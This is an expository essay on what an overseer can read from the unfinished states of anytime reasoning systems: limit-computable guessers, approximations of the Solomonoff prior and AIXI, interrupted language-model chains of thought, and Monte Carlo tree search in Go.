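# Reading the beliefs of anytime reasoning systems from their intermediate states

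## What it means to read a belief that is still being computed

Some reasoning systems take a long time to reach an answer, and a few never finish. A Go program searches through possible moves for as long as its clock allows. A language model may write thousands of words of working before it replies. Some idealised reasoners in mathematics have a definite opinion only at the end of an infinite computation. We can see what a system concluded by looking at its answer once it has finished, but it is much less clear what there is to look at while it is still computing.

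The difficulty matters most to an overseer, a person or program that reads a system's state to judge what it believes or will do. To stop an agent before it acts on a bad plan, an overseer has to read the plan while the agent is still forming it. "Belief" here means the system's answer to some question, with whatever probability it assigns to that answer. Philosophers have stricter accounts, some of them made for unfinished reasoning, but the difficulty arises even under this simple definition, and even in a program a few lines long.

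### A guess that is right in the limit

The program runs another program, P, one step at a time, and after each step it prints a guess about whether P ever halts. While P is still running, the guess is "never halts". If P halts, the program prints "halts" from then on.

When this halting guesser is run on two programs, one that counts to a million and stops and another that counts forever, it prints "never halts" for both for just under a million steps. Its output for the first then changes to "halts". For any program P, the guess changes at most once, and it is eventually right for good. An output of "halts" is as good as a proof, because P has stopped, but "never halts" after a billion steps means only that P has not stopped yet, and the next step could overturn it.

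The general theory of such procedures dates from two papers in the March 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. In *Limiting recursion*, Gold (1965) considered algorithms that produce an endless sequence of guesses, and counted a problem as solved in the limit if every guess after some finite point is the same correct answer. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) started from an ordinary decision procedure but allowed it to "change its mind" any finite number of times, and did not require that anyone be able to tell when it has finished.

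The modern term is *limit-computable*. A function f is limit-computable if there is an ordinary computable function g(n, s), the guess about question n after s steps, such that

f(n) = lim g(n, s) as s → ∞.

For yes-or-no questions, the limit exists only if the guess eventually stops changing. Guesses at quantities such as probabilities can approach a limit even if they keep changing forever. Leike and Hutter (2015) use this broader notion of a limit in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. They remark that a guess will be close to the truth if the program has run long enough, but that we do not know whether it has.

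Putnam also counted the changes of mind in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski's* (1961), the report that preceded the article. Questions that a program can decide outright need none, and questions like halting, where a program can confirm every "yes", need at most one. An overseer who knows the limit can treat the answer as final once the guesser has used its last permitted change. Before that, the overseer knows how many changes could still come, but not when.

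### Why no general test certifies that a guess has settled

The overseer would like to know how many steps to wait before trusting the guess. Dartmouth's lecture notes *The Limit Lemma* (2022) define a *modulus of convergence*, which gives this number, as a function m such that g(n, s) = f(n) for every s ≥ m(n), where g(n, s) is the guess about n at step s and f(n) is the value the guesses settle on.

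If a program could compute m, we could find f(n) by computing m(n), running the guesser for that many steps and reading off the guess. This procedure would always end with the right answer, so f would be computable in the ordinary sense. Therefore, if f is limit-computable but not computable, no program can compute m. The halting function is an example of such an f. If a program D could decide halting, a programmer could write another program that runs D on its own code and halts exactly when D's output is that it won't. D would be wrong about that program, so D cannot exist.

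A test applied to the current guess has the same problem. Suppose a program T inspects the guess about n at step s and reports, in finite time, whether it has settled. Suppose also that T never reports "settled" wrongly and eventually reports it for every n. Then the overseer could run T at each step in turn until it passed, and use that step as m(n). This would give a computable timetable, which is impossible. So any test for such a function either sometimes passes a guess that later changes or never passes any guess on some questions. The same argument rules out a test that can certify that a guess at a real-valued quantity is within whatever margin of its limit the overseer chooses.

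This result is about methods that must work in every case. An overseer who reads the code of one program and finds a plain infinite loop can be sure that it never halts. An overseer can also test half of the general question, because if the guesser keeps running and changes its guess, the earlier guess had not settled. Dartmouth's notes use this asymmetry to prove that the limit-computable functions are the ones a program could compute if it could look up the correct answer to any halting question.

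An overseer who attributes no belief to a system until its answer is certain may never attribute one, even if the system is right from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes a similar problem, in which an ornithologist examines ravens one at a time. A bold method conjectures after the first black raven that all ravens are black, and keeps to this unless a raven of another colour turns up. A sceptical method asserts only what the observations entail. If all ravens are in fact black, the bold method is right throughout, though nobody can be certain of it, while the sceptical method never answers the question. The halting guesser is a bold method that observes the steps of a program instead of ravens. If the program runs forever, the guesser's output is correct from the first step, but the overseer will never credit it with a belief about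 that program.

### Limits nobody reaches and runs nobody has finished

A user can stop an *anytime algorithm* at any moment and still get an answer, usually a better one the longer the algorithm has run. Dean and Boddy (1988) coined the term in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* for robots that must act on a deadline. In one of their examples, objects on a conveyor belt come into view from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and a robot beside the belt must classify each object before it reaches the end. More analysis makes a correct classification more likely, but the time available varies.

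Leike and Hutter describe any program that limit-computes a quantity as an anytime algorithm for it. This is looser than Dean and Boddy's use of the term, which required answers to improve in a well-behaved way over time, so that a designer could plan around a curve of quality against time (a performance profile). The halting guesser gives a designer nothing to plan around, because its guesses don't improve gradually. For the program that counts to a million, its guess is wrong until the count ends and right afterwards.

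Research on language models has adopted the term "anytime". *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) assumes that a user may interrupt a model's thinking at any time, and that the model should then summarise its best solution so far. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) reports that models behave roughly this way on mathematics and programming problems, with earlier interruptions producing worse results.

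The impossibility argument for the halting guesser does not carry over to language models, although the vocabulary does. The halting guesser may face a program that runs forever, in which case no amount of waiting is enough. A language model with a limit on the length of its output always stops, so its overseer can save a copy of its present state, run the copy to the end, and see what it answers. This takes extra computation and time, and the model may act before the copy finishes. The copy may also end somewhere different from the original, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Most neural networks also eventually reach a final answer, and the overseer's problem is to say something about that answer, or about the present state, before the answer arrives.

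### Five readings of one unfinished state

A *chain of thought* is the working a language model writes out before its final answer. The model produces it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) notes that models that work this way often do better than those that answer directly.

A *hidden state* is the vector of numbers that a neural network holds at a given layer, position or step. In a large language model it typically has thousands of entries, and a person usually learns nothing by looking at them.

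Researchers train a *probe*, a small model that predicts a chosen fact from another model's hidden states. They collect hidden states from many runs, label each with that fact (for example, which option the model eventually chose), and fit the probe to the labels. If the probe predicts well on new runs, the hidden states contained information about the fact in a form the probe could extract.

In an invented example, a model is told that a shop raises an $80 price by 25% and then cuts the new price by 10%. It is asked whether the final price is (A) $92, (B) $100, (C) $90 or (D) $88. The correct answer is C. The model has worked out that 80 × 1.25 = 100 and is writing about a shortcut, netting the two percentages to 15%, which would give A, when the overseer pauses it.

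| Reading | What the overseer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted answer | Makes the model answer at once | B with probability 0.6, C 0.3, A 0.1 |
| Forecast of the final answer | Lets ten copies run on to the end | Seven end at C |
| Decodable content | Applies a probe to the hidden state | The probe favours C |
| Stated answer | Reads the text so far | The text is discussing A |
| Content in use | Changes the interim result from 100 to 120 | The next step gives 108, where it would have given 90 |

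Nothing is wrong with this model. B is a natural immediate answer when the last figure calculated was 100, and most continuations go on to apply the discount. The shortcut may appear in the text only so that the model can reject it.

Researchers obtain the interrupted answer in slightly different ways. *STEP* (2026) appends "Final Answer:" to the truncated working and reads the model's probabilities over the options from a single pass, without generating more text. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) open a side branch that closes the working and lets the model write up to 48 tokens of answer, while the original chain continues undisturbed. The choice can matter because a model told to stop may carry on working inside its answer, which *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* calls "reasoning leakage". An overseer who allows room for this is reading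 a later state than the one at which they interrupted the model.

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) defines the forecast as the probability of each final answer, averaged over every way the model might continue from its present text and weighted by how likely each continuation is. Sampling continuations gives an estimate but takes some compute. If seven of ten sampled continuations end in the same answer, the true probability of that answer could still be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

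Zhou and colleagues point out that an exact forecast has no expected change, because if it were expected to rise, it should be higher already. The interrupted answer, however, can change in a predictable direction. The two must agree when the chain ends, so the gap between them equals the expected remaining change in the interrupted answer. In the example, if the sampled 0.7 is treated as exact, the interrupted probability of C is 0.3 and must rise by 0.4 on average before the end. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* proves that the chance of a correct final answer rises on average along chains that turn out to be correct. This does not contradict the point about forecasts, because an overseer in the middle of a chain does not know whether it will turn out to be correct.

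These readings can differ widely in a real model. At 90 points where a small reasoning model already held the correct answer to a mathematics problem, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence into its working that claimed an earlier error and gave a wrong answer. The model was then right 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately and 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue, compared with 94.4% without the false hint. An overseer who saw only the first figure would think the model had abandoned its answer. The readings are usually closer without such deliberate interference. At 379 points where the same model held a correct answer and nobody interfered, all four fresh continuations kept that answer in 348 cases.

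The probe's result for C needs more caution than the forecast's, even though the two agree. The hidden state may contain the 100 and the 10% cut, and a sufficiently powerful probe could do the last multiplication itself. Or the state may contain the answer in a form that no later step uses. An intervention can test this directly. If changing 100 to 120 changes the next line to 108, the interim result is feeding the computation in the way its meaning predicts. This shows that the number is being used, but not which option the model favours. The stated answer is the easiest reading to obtain and the easiest to overinterpret, since text can mention an option without endorsing it, and Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues cite several studies in which the written working may not reflect what determined the answer.

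An overseer will often also want to know when the model settled on its answer. From here on, *commitment* means the point after which a system's answer, as read by a stated method, no longer changes. (Zhou and colleagues use the same word for the probability that the interrupted answer is correct.) The method must be stated because the false hint could move this point a long way under one method and hardly at all under another. Even in a run that is certain to end, commitment can be identified only in retrospect. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues place it at the first position from which one answer keeps its forecast probability above a threshold at every later position, so nobody can compute it until the later positions exist.

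## The Solomonoff prior approximated from below

The halting guesser deals with one yes-or-no question at a time. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a reasoner that predicts whole sequences of bits, and it too reaches its answers only in the limit. It assigns a probability to the next bit based on every program that could have produced the sequence so far. If the bits come from any source that a computer could simulate, even a random one, its predictions converge to the source's true probabilities. No computer can calculate these predictions exactly, so anyone using them has to stop the calculation early and read off an approximation.

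### Adding up programs

Imagine feeding a universal computer an endless stream of coin flips and letting it treat the flips as its program. It prints its output one bit at a time and never erases any of it. The *Solomonoff prior* M(x) is the probability that this output begins with the string x. A program p that is |p| bits long comes up with probability 2^−|p|, so

M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

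The sum counts each program once, when the computer has read enough flips to print x. A three-bit program contributes 1/8 and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so strings that some short program can print get most of the probability. For example, a short loop can print a million ones in a row, so that string gets far more probability than a string of a million coin flips, which almost always needs a program about as long as itself.

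Leike and Hutter describe approximating M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^−|p| to a total each time a program p finishes printing x. A program cannot erase what it has printed, so the total never falls. It converges to M(x), so at every stage it is a lower bound on M(x). A quantity that a program can approach from below in this way is called *lower semicomputable*.

Predictions are harder because they are ratios. After seeing x, the probability that the next bit is 0 is M(x0) divided by M(x0) + M(x1). The running totals for M(x0) and M(x1) both rise, but at different times, so the ratio can move in either direction.

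### A worked example

Suppose a toy machine has only four programs, and all of them print a 1 first. Two are three bits long, and one quickly prints 10 while the other quickly prints 11. A two-bit program takes longer and prints 10. A one-bit program prints 11 after a very long calculation. Their weights are 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, which add up to 1.

| Stage | Weight found for 10 | Weight found for 11 | Unresolved weight | Estimated probability of 0 after 1 | Sound interval |
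|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 to 7/8 |
| Later | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/8 to 7/8 |
| End | 3/8 | 5/8 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The weights for 10 and 11 never fall, but the estimated probability goes from 1/2 up to 3/4 and then down to 3/8. The second estimate uses more computation than the first but is three times as far from the final value. More generally, Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that extra steps never make an approximation from below less accurate, but this is not guaranteed for a quantity that is only limit-computable.

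The interval in the last column does come with a guarantee. At the early stage, programs with a total weight of 3/4 have not yet printed a second bit. If they all went on to print 11, the probability of 0 would end at 1/8, and if they all printed 10 it would end at 7/8. In general, if the overseer has found weight a for one continuation and b for the other, and weight u is unresolved, the final probability of the first continuation lies between

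a / (a + b + u) and (a + u) / (a + b + u).

More computation can only narrow this interval. In the example, the final value is at the very bottom of the later interval, so the overseer would have had no reason to favour the middle.

### Why the interval may never close

If the one-bit program instead runs forever without printing anything, the final probability of 0 after 1 is 3/4, and the estimate is right from the later stage onwards. But the interval stays at 3/8 to 7/8 forever. To shrink it, the overseer would have to know that the program will never print anything, which is the halting problem again.

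An overseer who can prove that a particular program will never print another bit may remove its weight. But no method can close the interval for every string because, as with the halting guesser, such a method would make the predictions computable. Leike and Hutter use a diagonal argument to show that they are not. In outline, if a program could compute the predictions, another program could use them to print, at every step, a bit to which they give a probability of at most 0.6 (a half, plus some room for rounding). The prior probability of the first t bits would then be at most about 0.6^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. But a program printed those bits, so their prior probability can never fall below that program's fixed weight.

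The interval can also become useless as data accumulate. Suppose the overseer has watched 20 coin flips. The programs that reproduce them might weigh about a millionth in total, split evenly between the two possible next bits. If silent programs that nobody has ruled out weigh 1/100, the sound interval for the next bit runs from below 0.0001 to above 0.9999. The plain estimate of 1/2 is about right, but the overseer can't prove it. The problem is less severe when the data are predictable, because the weight of the matching programs stays above a fixed positive value.

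### Which versions can be approximated

Some programs print a 1 and then stall, so M(1) is usually larger than M(10) + M(11), and the probabilities of the possible next bits add up to less than one. One repair is to rescale them, as the ratio above does. The other is to discard every program that prints only finitely many bits, because a program that stalls is a poor explanation of a sequence that continues. Leike and Hutter show that no algorithm can compute the resulting prior, even in the limit.

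| Version | Probability of a string | Probability of the next bits |
|---|---|---|
| M as defined | Lower semicomputable | Limit-computable |
| M rescaled | Limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| M without stalling programs | Not limit-computable | Not limit-computable |
| M without stalling programs, rescaled | Not limit-computable | Not limit-computable |

None of the eight quantities is computable, and only the first can be approximated from one side. The four negative results hold for specially built universal machines, so they might not hold for others.

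Stalled programs are hard to discard because a program may stop printing after a million bits or resume after a year of silence. A procedure that labels a program "stalled" during each pause and "still going" after each new bit can switch between the two forever. Leike and Hutter turn this into a proof by building a machine with one special program for each number n. That program prints a marker string, and then prints zeros forever only if the answer to the nth case of a certain hard question is yes. The rest of the machine gives equal weight to the marker and its bitwise complement. The marker's probability therefore exceeds its complement's by 2^−(n+2) if the answer is yes, and the two are equal if it is no. Anyone who could approximate these probabilities in the limit could also answer the hard question in the limit, which is impossible for the question they chose.

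### AIXI and the problem of ties

AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, extends Solomonoff's method of prediction to choosing actions. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It predicts the results of its actions with an analogue of the Solomonoff prior and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI is not computable on any universal machine. If it were, a programmer could write an environment that runs AIXI's policy and gives no reward while the agent follows it, but gives full reward forever once the agent deviates. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from following its own policy. But its prior gives this environment a fixed positive weight, so deviating would eventually have the higher expected value, which contradicts the policy's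 optimality.

AIXI is not limit-computable by default either, partly because of ties. When two actions have exactly the same value, the estimates of their values converge, but which estimate is higher can change at every stage, so the approximation's preferred action may never settle. Either action would be fine, but it is hard to find out that they are tied. An *ε-optimal* agent avoids this problem because it can follow any policy whose value is always within a small margin ε of the best. For example, it can keep its current choice until another action's estimated value is higher by a fixed amount, and it stops switching once the estimates have nearly converged.

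The other obstacle is that the original definition of value over an unlimited future conditions on the agent surviving forever. Conditioning on survival raises the same kind of question as discarding stalled programs, and under this definition even ε-optimal AIXI is not limit-computable on some universal machines. Leike and Hutter instead define value recursively, one step at a time. With this change, or with a fixed lifetime, an ε-optimal AIXI is limit-computable. Their bounds do not settle whether the exactly optimal agent is limit-computable in those two cases.

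So an overseer who stops an approximation of AIXI can read its current choice of action, but that action may be tied with another in a way the approximation will never resolve. The overseer would learn more from the estimated values of the actions.

### Neth's dilemma

Critics have long objected that the Solomonoff prior depends on the choice of universal machine and that it cannot be computed. Defenders usually reply that priors based on different machines converge to the same predictions as data accumulate, and that computable approximations exist. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these two replies are in tension, because computable approximations need not converge to each other.

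The convergence reply works for the exact priors. Each gives positive weight to every computable source, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the theorem that this is enough for accurate predictions in the long run. Two priors that both converge to the true probabilities also converge to each other. This convergence is guaranteed only for computable sources. Sterkenburg notes that for any two Solomonoff priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other.

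The reply fails for computable approximations. We can show this with a version of the diagonal argument that Putnam used against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic in 1963. For any computable predictor A, we can write a program that prints a sequence z, choosing at each step a bit to which A gives a probability of at most 1/2. Let B be a second predictor that starts with even odds between A and the hypothesis that the data are z. If the data are z, B gives the next bit a probability above 99.9% after ten bits, while A never gives it more than 1/2. A and B therefore disagree forever on a computable sequence. Both also count as approximations of a Solomonoff prior, since Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor is one for a suitable choice of universal machine and limits on computation.

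A defender could answer that an approximation is only a tool for finding out what the ideal predicts. If we fix the machine and the data and keep adding computation, all approximations approach the same value. This seems right to me, but a predictor has to answer before the next bit arrives, so it needs a rule for when to stop computing. Sterkenburg objects that if this rule is computable, the resulting predictor is computable too and fails on a sequence like z. If the rule is not computable, no algorithm can follow it, so the ideal remains out of reach.

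Another possible answer is that the failures are rare. Li and Teng (2026) don't discuss Neth, but in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* they calculate how much prediction error an approximation can add. They measure an approximate predictor by η, its expected extra loss in bits compared with the ideal predictor, on data drawn from the prior. Averaged over environments by prior weight, the extra prediction error is at most proportional to η. In a single environment of prior weight w, however, it can be as large as η/w, up to a constant. Since w shrinks exponentially with the length of the shortest program for the environment, the worst-case error grows exponentially with that length.

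They construct the worst case by choosing a string with a prior probability of 1/1000 and an environment that is certain to produce it. They then alter the ideal predictor so that, after this string, it gives 50–50 odds for each of the environment's next 1,000 bits. On data drawn from the prior, this adds at most one bit to the expected total loss because the string appears so rarely, but in the chosen environment it ruins 1,000 predictions in a row. An overseer who tested the predictor on typical data would see almost nothing wrong.

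This result makes Neth's dilemma less serious but does not resolve it. Li and Teng prove that any predictor with a finite η over an unlimited sequence has a finite total error in every computable environment. Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor can achieve this, so for predictors we can run, η is finite only over a limited number of predictions.

### Reflective oracles and self-prediction

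AIXI also has trouble predicting agents like itself. Its hypotheses cover environments that a computer can simulate, but its own policy isn't computable, so they may not include a world that contains another AIXI. Giving the agent more computing power doesn't help if the other agents get it too. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) avoids this problem with a *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device.

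A query specifies a program, an input and a number p, and the oracle answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, but may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. This avoids a paradox when a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. The oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and either answer is allowed.

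The oracle's output is also not fully determined when a program may never answer. In the toy example with the silent one-bit program, the machine prints 0 as its second bit with probability 3/8, prints 1 with probability 1/8, and otherwise prints nothing more. The oracle may assign 0 any probability from 3/8 to 7/8, the interval that the overseer could never close, and it uses that value consistently, including for other programs that run this one. The value is a convention and doesn't show whether the silent program will ever print. Leike and colleagues prove that reflective oracles cannot in general be used to decide halting.

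They also prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm builds it from partial oracles. The kth one assigns each of the first k queries a probability of answering yes, rounded to a multiple of 2^−k. A computer can check in finite time whether these answers fit what the programs do in their first k steps. The algorithm then tries to extend the partial oracle to one more query with finer rounding, and backtracks if no extension fits. There are only finitely many options at each level and at least one path that continues forever, so the answer to any query eventually settles. Until then, an answer can fit everything checked so far and still belong to a path that the algorithm will abandon.

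Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use these oracles to build a version of Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions rather than planning them all. It predicts them with a weighted mixture of possible policies, as it might predict another agent's, and chooses the next action that looks best given those predictions. Earlier work on Self-AIXI assumed that the agent's actual policy was among those it considered possible, but did not construct a set of policies for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues show that the policies computable with a reflective oracle form such a set. Since the oracle can be limit-computable, the agent can be too. Ties are no longer an obstacle, because the oracle may randomise when two actions have exactly the same value.

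The beliefs are consistent in that the agent gives its real policy a positive prior probability. They need not be accurate early on, and an approximation stopped part-way may not even be consistent. Wyeth and colleagues also say that proofs that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI still have gaps. They find it hard to justify assuming that all agents in a group use the same oracle, though the assumption is more natural for a single agent predicting itself.

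### What an overseer may say at stage t

For a single string, the overseer can always say that M(x) is at least the total found so far. For a prediction, they can state the sound interval. They can also report the current ratio (3/4 at the later stage of the toy example) as an interrupted answer, as long as nobody takes it for the final value.

Often the overseer only wants to know which bit is more likely. In the notation above, the first continuation is certain to finish ahead if a > b + u, meaning that its lead exceeds the amount still unresolved. At the later stage, 10 leads 11 by 1/4, but 1/2 is still unresolved, so the overseer can't yet tell which will finish ahead, and 11 eventually does. If two continuations are exactly tied in the end, the overseer will never be able to declare a winner.

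Two overseers who run the same machine's programs in different orders may report different ratios at stage t. Both intervals contain the final value, so the overseers can safely combine them by taking the overlap. If the overseers use different universal machines, they have no shared final value, and their intervals may not overlap.

To forecast the final value, the overseer has to assume something about the unresolved programs. Using the current ratio as the forecast assumes that the unresolved weight will split between the two continuations in the same proportion as the weight already found. This assumption fails badly in the toy example, because the slowest program is the heaviest and disagrees with most of the others. An overseer who had watched many similar runs might learn a better assumption, but they should state it with the forecast, because the interval alone gives no reason to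 prefer one value inside it to another.

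## A Go program stopped during its search

An overseer who has seen many similar runs can infer more about an unfinished one, and a Go program can supply thousands. The program's provisional evaluation is also easy to find, because at any moment in a search it stores a visit count and an estimated chance of winning for each move it is considering. A user who stops the search gets the move that looks best so far.

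### How the search builds an opinion

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture stones by surrounding them. A program can't check every continuation, so the strongest ones sample them with *Monte Carlo tree search*. The program stores a tree of positions, with the current position at the root and a branch for each move. In each *simulation*, it starts at the root and chooses one move per position until it reaches a position that is new to the tree. It estimates who will win from there, either by playing random moves to the end of the game or by using a neural network. Then it adds one visit to each position on the path and includes the new estimate in that position's average.

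The program has to divide its simulations between moves that look good and moves it has hardly tried. UCT, the algorithm that Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* in 2006, gives each move a score and follows the highest. In its basic form the score is

average result + √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the number of visits to the position and n is the number that went on to this move. A neglected move has a small n and so a large bonus, which means that the search eventually returns to every move. Kocsis and Szepesvári wanted a small chance of error if someone stops the search early, and convergence to the best move if nobody does.

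DeepMind's AlphaGo and its successors use a different bonus. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) gives it as cP√N / (n + 1), where c is a constant and P is the probability a neural network assigns to the move before any search.

### A refuted move that stays on top

Suppose a program must choose between moves A and B, and its network gives each a P of 0.5. Every visit to B returns a winning chance of 0.5. A returns 0.8 if the opponent makes the obvious reply, but another reply refutes A and returns 0.1. The network gives the obvious reply a P of 0.95 and the refutation 0.05. We can run AlphaGo's rule on this tree by hand, setting c = 1, counting untried moves as losses, and breaking ties in favor of A and the obvious reply.

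| Simulations | Visits to A | Estimate for A | Visits to B | Estimate for B | Move if stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 46 | 0.80 | 9 | 0.50 | A |
| 100 | 68 | 0.57 | 32 | 0.50 | A |
| 200 | 85 | 0.48 | 115 | 0.50 | B |

The search doesn't try the refutation until simulation 56, because the network gives it a low prior probability, which keeps its bonus too small. Every later visit to A in the table goes through the refutation. But the estimate for A is an average that still includes 46 visits through the obvious reply, so it doesn't fall below B's until simulation 159. B overtakes A in visits at simulation 163.

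An overseer who interrupts at simulation 100 therefore gets A, although the tree has contained the refutation for 44 simulations. The overseer could instead read the stored tree directly and assume that the opponent will pick the better reply, which gives A a value of 0.1 and makes B clearly the better move. They could also run a copy for another hundred simulations and see it switch to B. The estimates alone give some warning, since A's has fallen with every recent visit while B's has stayed steady.

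### What a performance profile adds

Dean and Boddy distinguished several shapes of performance profile, the curve of an answer's quality against running time. With one-shot improvement, the answer is worthless until some fixed time and never improves after that. With diminishing returns, each extra second adds no more than the one before. A robot with several diminishing-returns problems can give each slice of time to the problem whose profile is currently steepest, as long as that problem's deadline has not passed.

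Kocsis and Szepesvári measured a profile for UCT on 200 random game trees, with 200 runs on each, recording how often it would pick a wrong move if stopped after a given number of simulations. UCT's failure rate fell towards zero, and the number of simulations needed grew roughly as the square root of the number of leaves in the tree. Plain Monte Carlo search, which samples all moves equally, levelled off at a substantial failure rate. An overseer who saw only that plain Monte Carlo's answers had stopped changing might have taken them for correct.

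A profile can help an overseer judge a single interrupted answer. Suppose the overseer collects 1,000 positions whose best moves are known from far longer searches, and the program, stopped at 1,000 simulations, picks a different move in 80 of them. Its interrupted answer on a similar new position then has about an 8% chance of being wrong. The overseer can refine this estimate by comparing visit counts. If the leading move had at least twice the visits of its nearest rival in 700 positions, and 14 of the 80 errors were among these, the chance of error is 2% with such a lead and 22% without one. These figures assume that the new position resembles the sample and that the longer searches were right.

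A *contract algorithm* must be given its running time at the start, and it may have nothing useful to return until that time is up. A programmer can make it interruptible by running it repeatedly with longer and longer contracts. If the runs last 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, a user who interrupts just before 15 seconds have passed gets the answer from the 4-second run. That answer can't change between seconds 7 and 15, so its stability in that period isn't evidence that the computation has settled. Once the first run has finished, doubling ensures that the total time elapsed is never more than four times the length of the run that produced the current answer. Zilberstein's *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* shows how to choose the best sequence of runs, with or without statistics about the deadline. His *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (1996) surveys the harder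 problem of controlling systems built from several anytime algorithms.

### The value of further computation

A profile describes what extra time achieves on average. A program can also estimate what it would gain from one more computation in its present state. This *value of computation* is the expected value of the move it would choose afterwards, minus the value of the move it would choose now. Suppose move A has a winning chance of 0.6, and a computation will show that move B's chance is either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability. The program would switch to B in the first case and keep A in the second, for an average of 0.7. The value of the computation is therefore 0.1, and the program should run it if using the time lowers its chance of winning by less than that. If the computation could only show B's chance to be 0.55 or 0.45, its value would be zero, because the program would play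 A either way.

*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) used estimates of this kind to control an Othello program. The program soundly beat a standard alpha-beta search that used the same evaluation function, while examining significantly fewer positions. UCT has no comparable rule for stopping. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) explains that UCT draws on the theory of slot-machine gambling, where each trial is a real bet and the trials never end.

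The usual estimate looks only one computation ahead, so a program that relies on it tends to stop too early. Suppose A's winning chance is known to be 0.48, and B has won three of eight simulated games. In the model Hay and colleagues use, B's estimated chance is (3 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.40. One more win would raise it to about 0.45, still below A's, so a single simulation has no value. Two more wins would raise it to 0.50 and change the choice. *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012) reports that single samples often have zero estimated value for this reason. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step estimate favours continuing, the best policy also continues. The converse fails, so a program that stops on this rule may still have had good reason to continue.

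An overseer may also want more computation than the program needs to choose its move. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that if the final output is a probability, scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the truth, the one-step value of a computation equals the information it is expected to provide. Learning whether B is 0.55 or 0.45 helps an overseer judge how close the decision was, even though it doesn't help the program choose.

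### Convergence that can take too long

Kocsis and Szepesvári gave a proof that UCT's chance of choosing the wrong move at the root goes to zero as simulations accumulate. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that the proof is incomplete because it relies on an independence condition that fails in a tree, where the result of a simulation depends on what earlier simulations found further down. They proved convergence for a version whose bonus grows as N^(1/4) / n^(1/2). Its error is at most a fraction of the error in the leaf evaluations, plus a term that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of simulations. Their proof covers problems in which moves have predictable results, and *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) cites an extension to problems in which the results are random.

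The constants hidden in such results can be enormous. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) gives an example in which a player has D turns and may stop or continue at each. Stopping at the first turn earns a reward of 1 − 1/D, stopping at the second earns 1 − 2/D, and so on down to zero. A player who continues every time earns 1. With 20 turns, the search finds 0.95 at once, then finds only lower rewards along the right path until it reaches the end.

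Until the search has found the full reward, continuing always looks at least 1/D worse than stopping, and only the bonus can make up the difference. Orseau and Munos show that under AlphaGo's rule, visiting one turn m times requires visiting the turn before it at least (m / cPD)² times. Once m is large, the required number of visits roughly squares with each step back towards the root. For D = 20 and cP = 2, their formula gives at least 2^256 simulations, or about 10^77, before the search finds the best path. The worked figure in their paper is larger, but doesn't follow from the formula. A program that checked every leaf of a binary tree of that depth would finish after about a million leaves. The original UCT bonus has an even higher lower bound, a tower of exponentials whose height grows with D.

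Stopping this search at a feasible budget would give the wrong move, and that move would look stable. The estimated value would be close, at about 0.95 when the true value is 1. As with AIXI's near-ties, the value is safer to read than the choice.

Coquelin and Munos trace the problem to the score, a move's average result plus a bonus, which UCT treats as an upper bound on the move's value. The average mixes results from a changing pattern of choices below the move, so the sum is not a true bound. They give a larger bonus that makes it one, but the search then samples almost evenly for a time exponential in the depth, even in easy trees. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) objects that worst-case results do not explain why UCT does well in Go with the limited number of simulations available during a game. This is a reason to trust a measured profile over the general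 theorem, whether the profile is better or worse than the theorem suggests.

### When looking further ahead makes things worse

In some games, deeper search produces worse judgments. Early game programs evaluated positions at a fixed depth and passed the results back up the search tree by *minimax*, which assumes that each side picks the move best for itself. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006), attempts to explain why this works led Dana Nau and Donald Beal to find, around 1980, that minimax can amplify errors in the evaluations.

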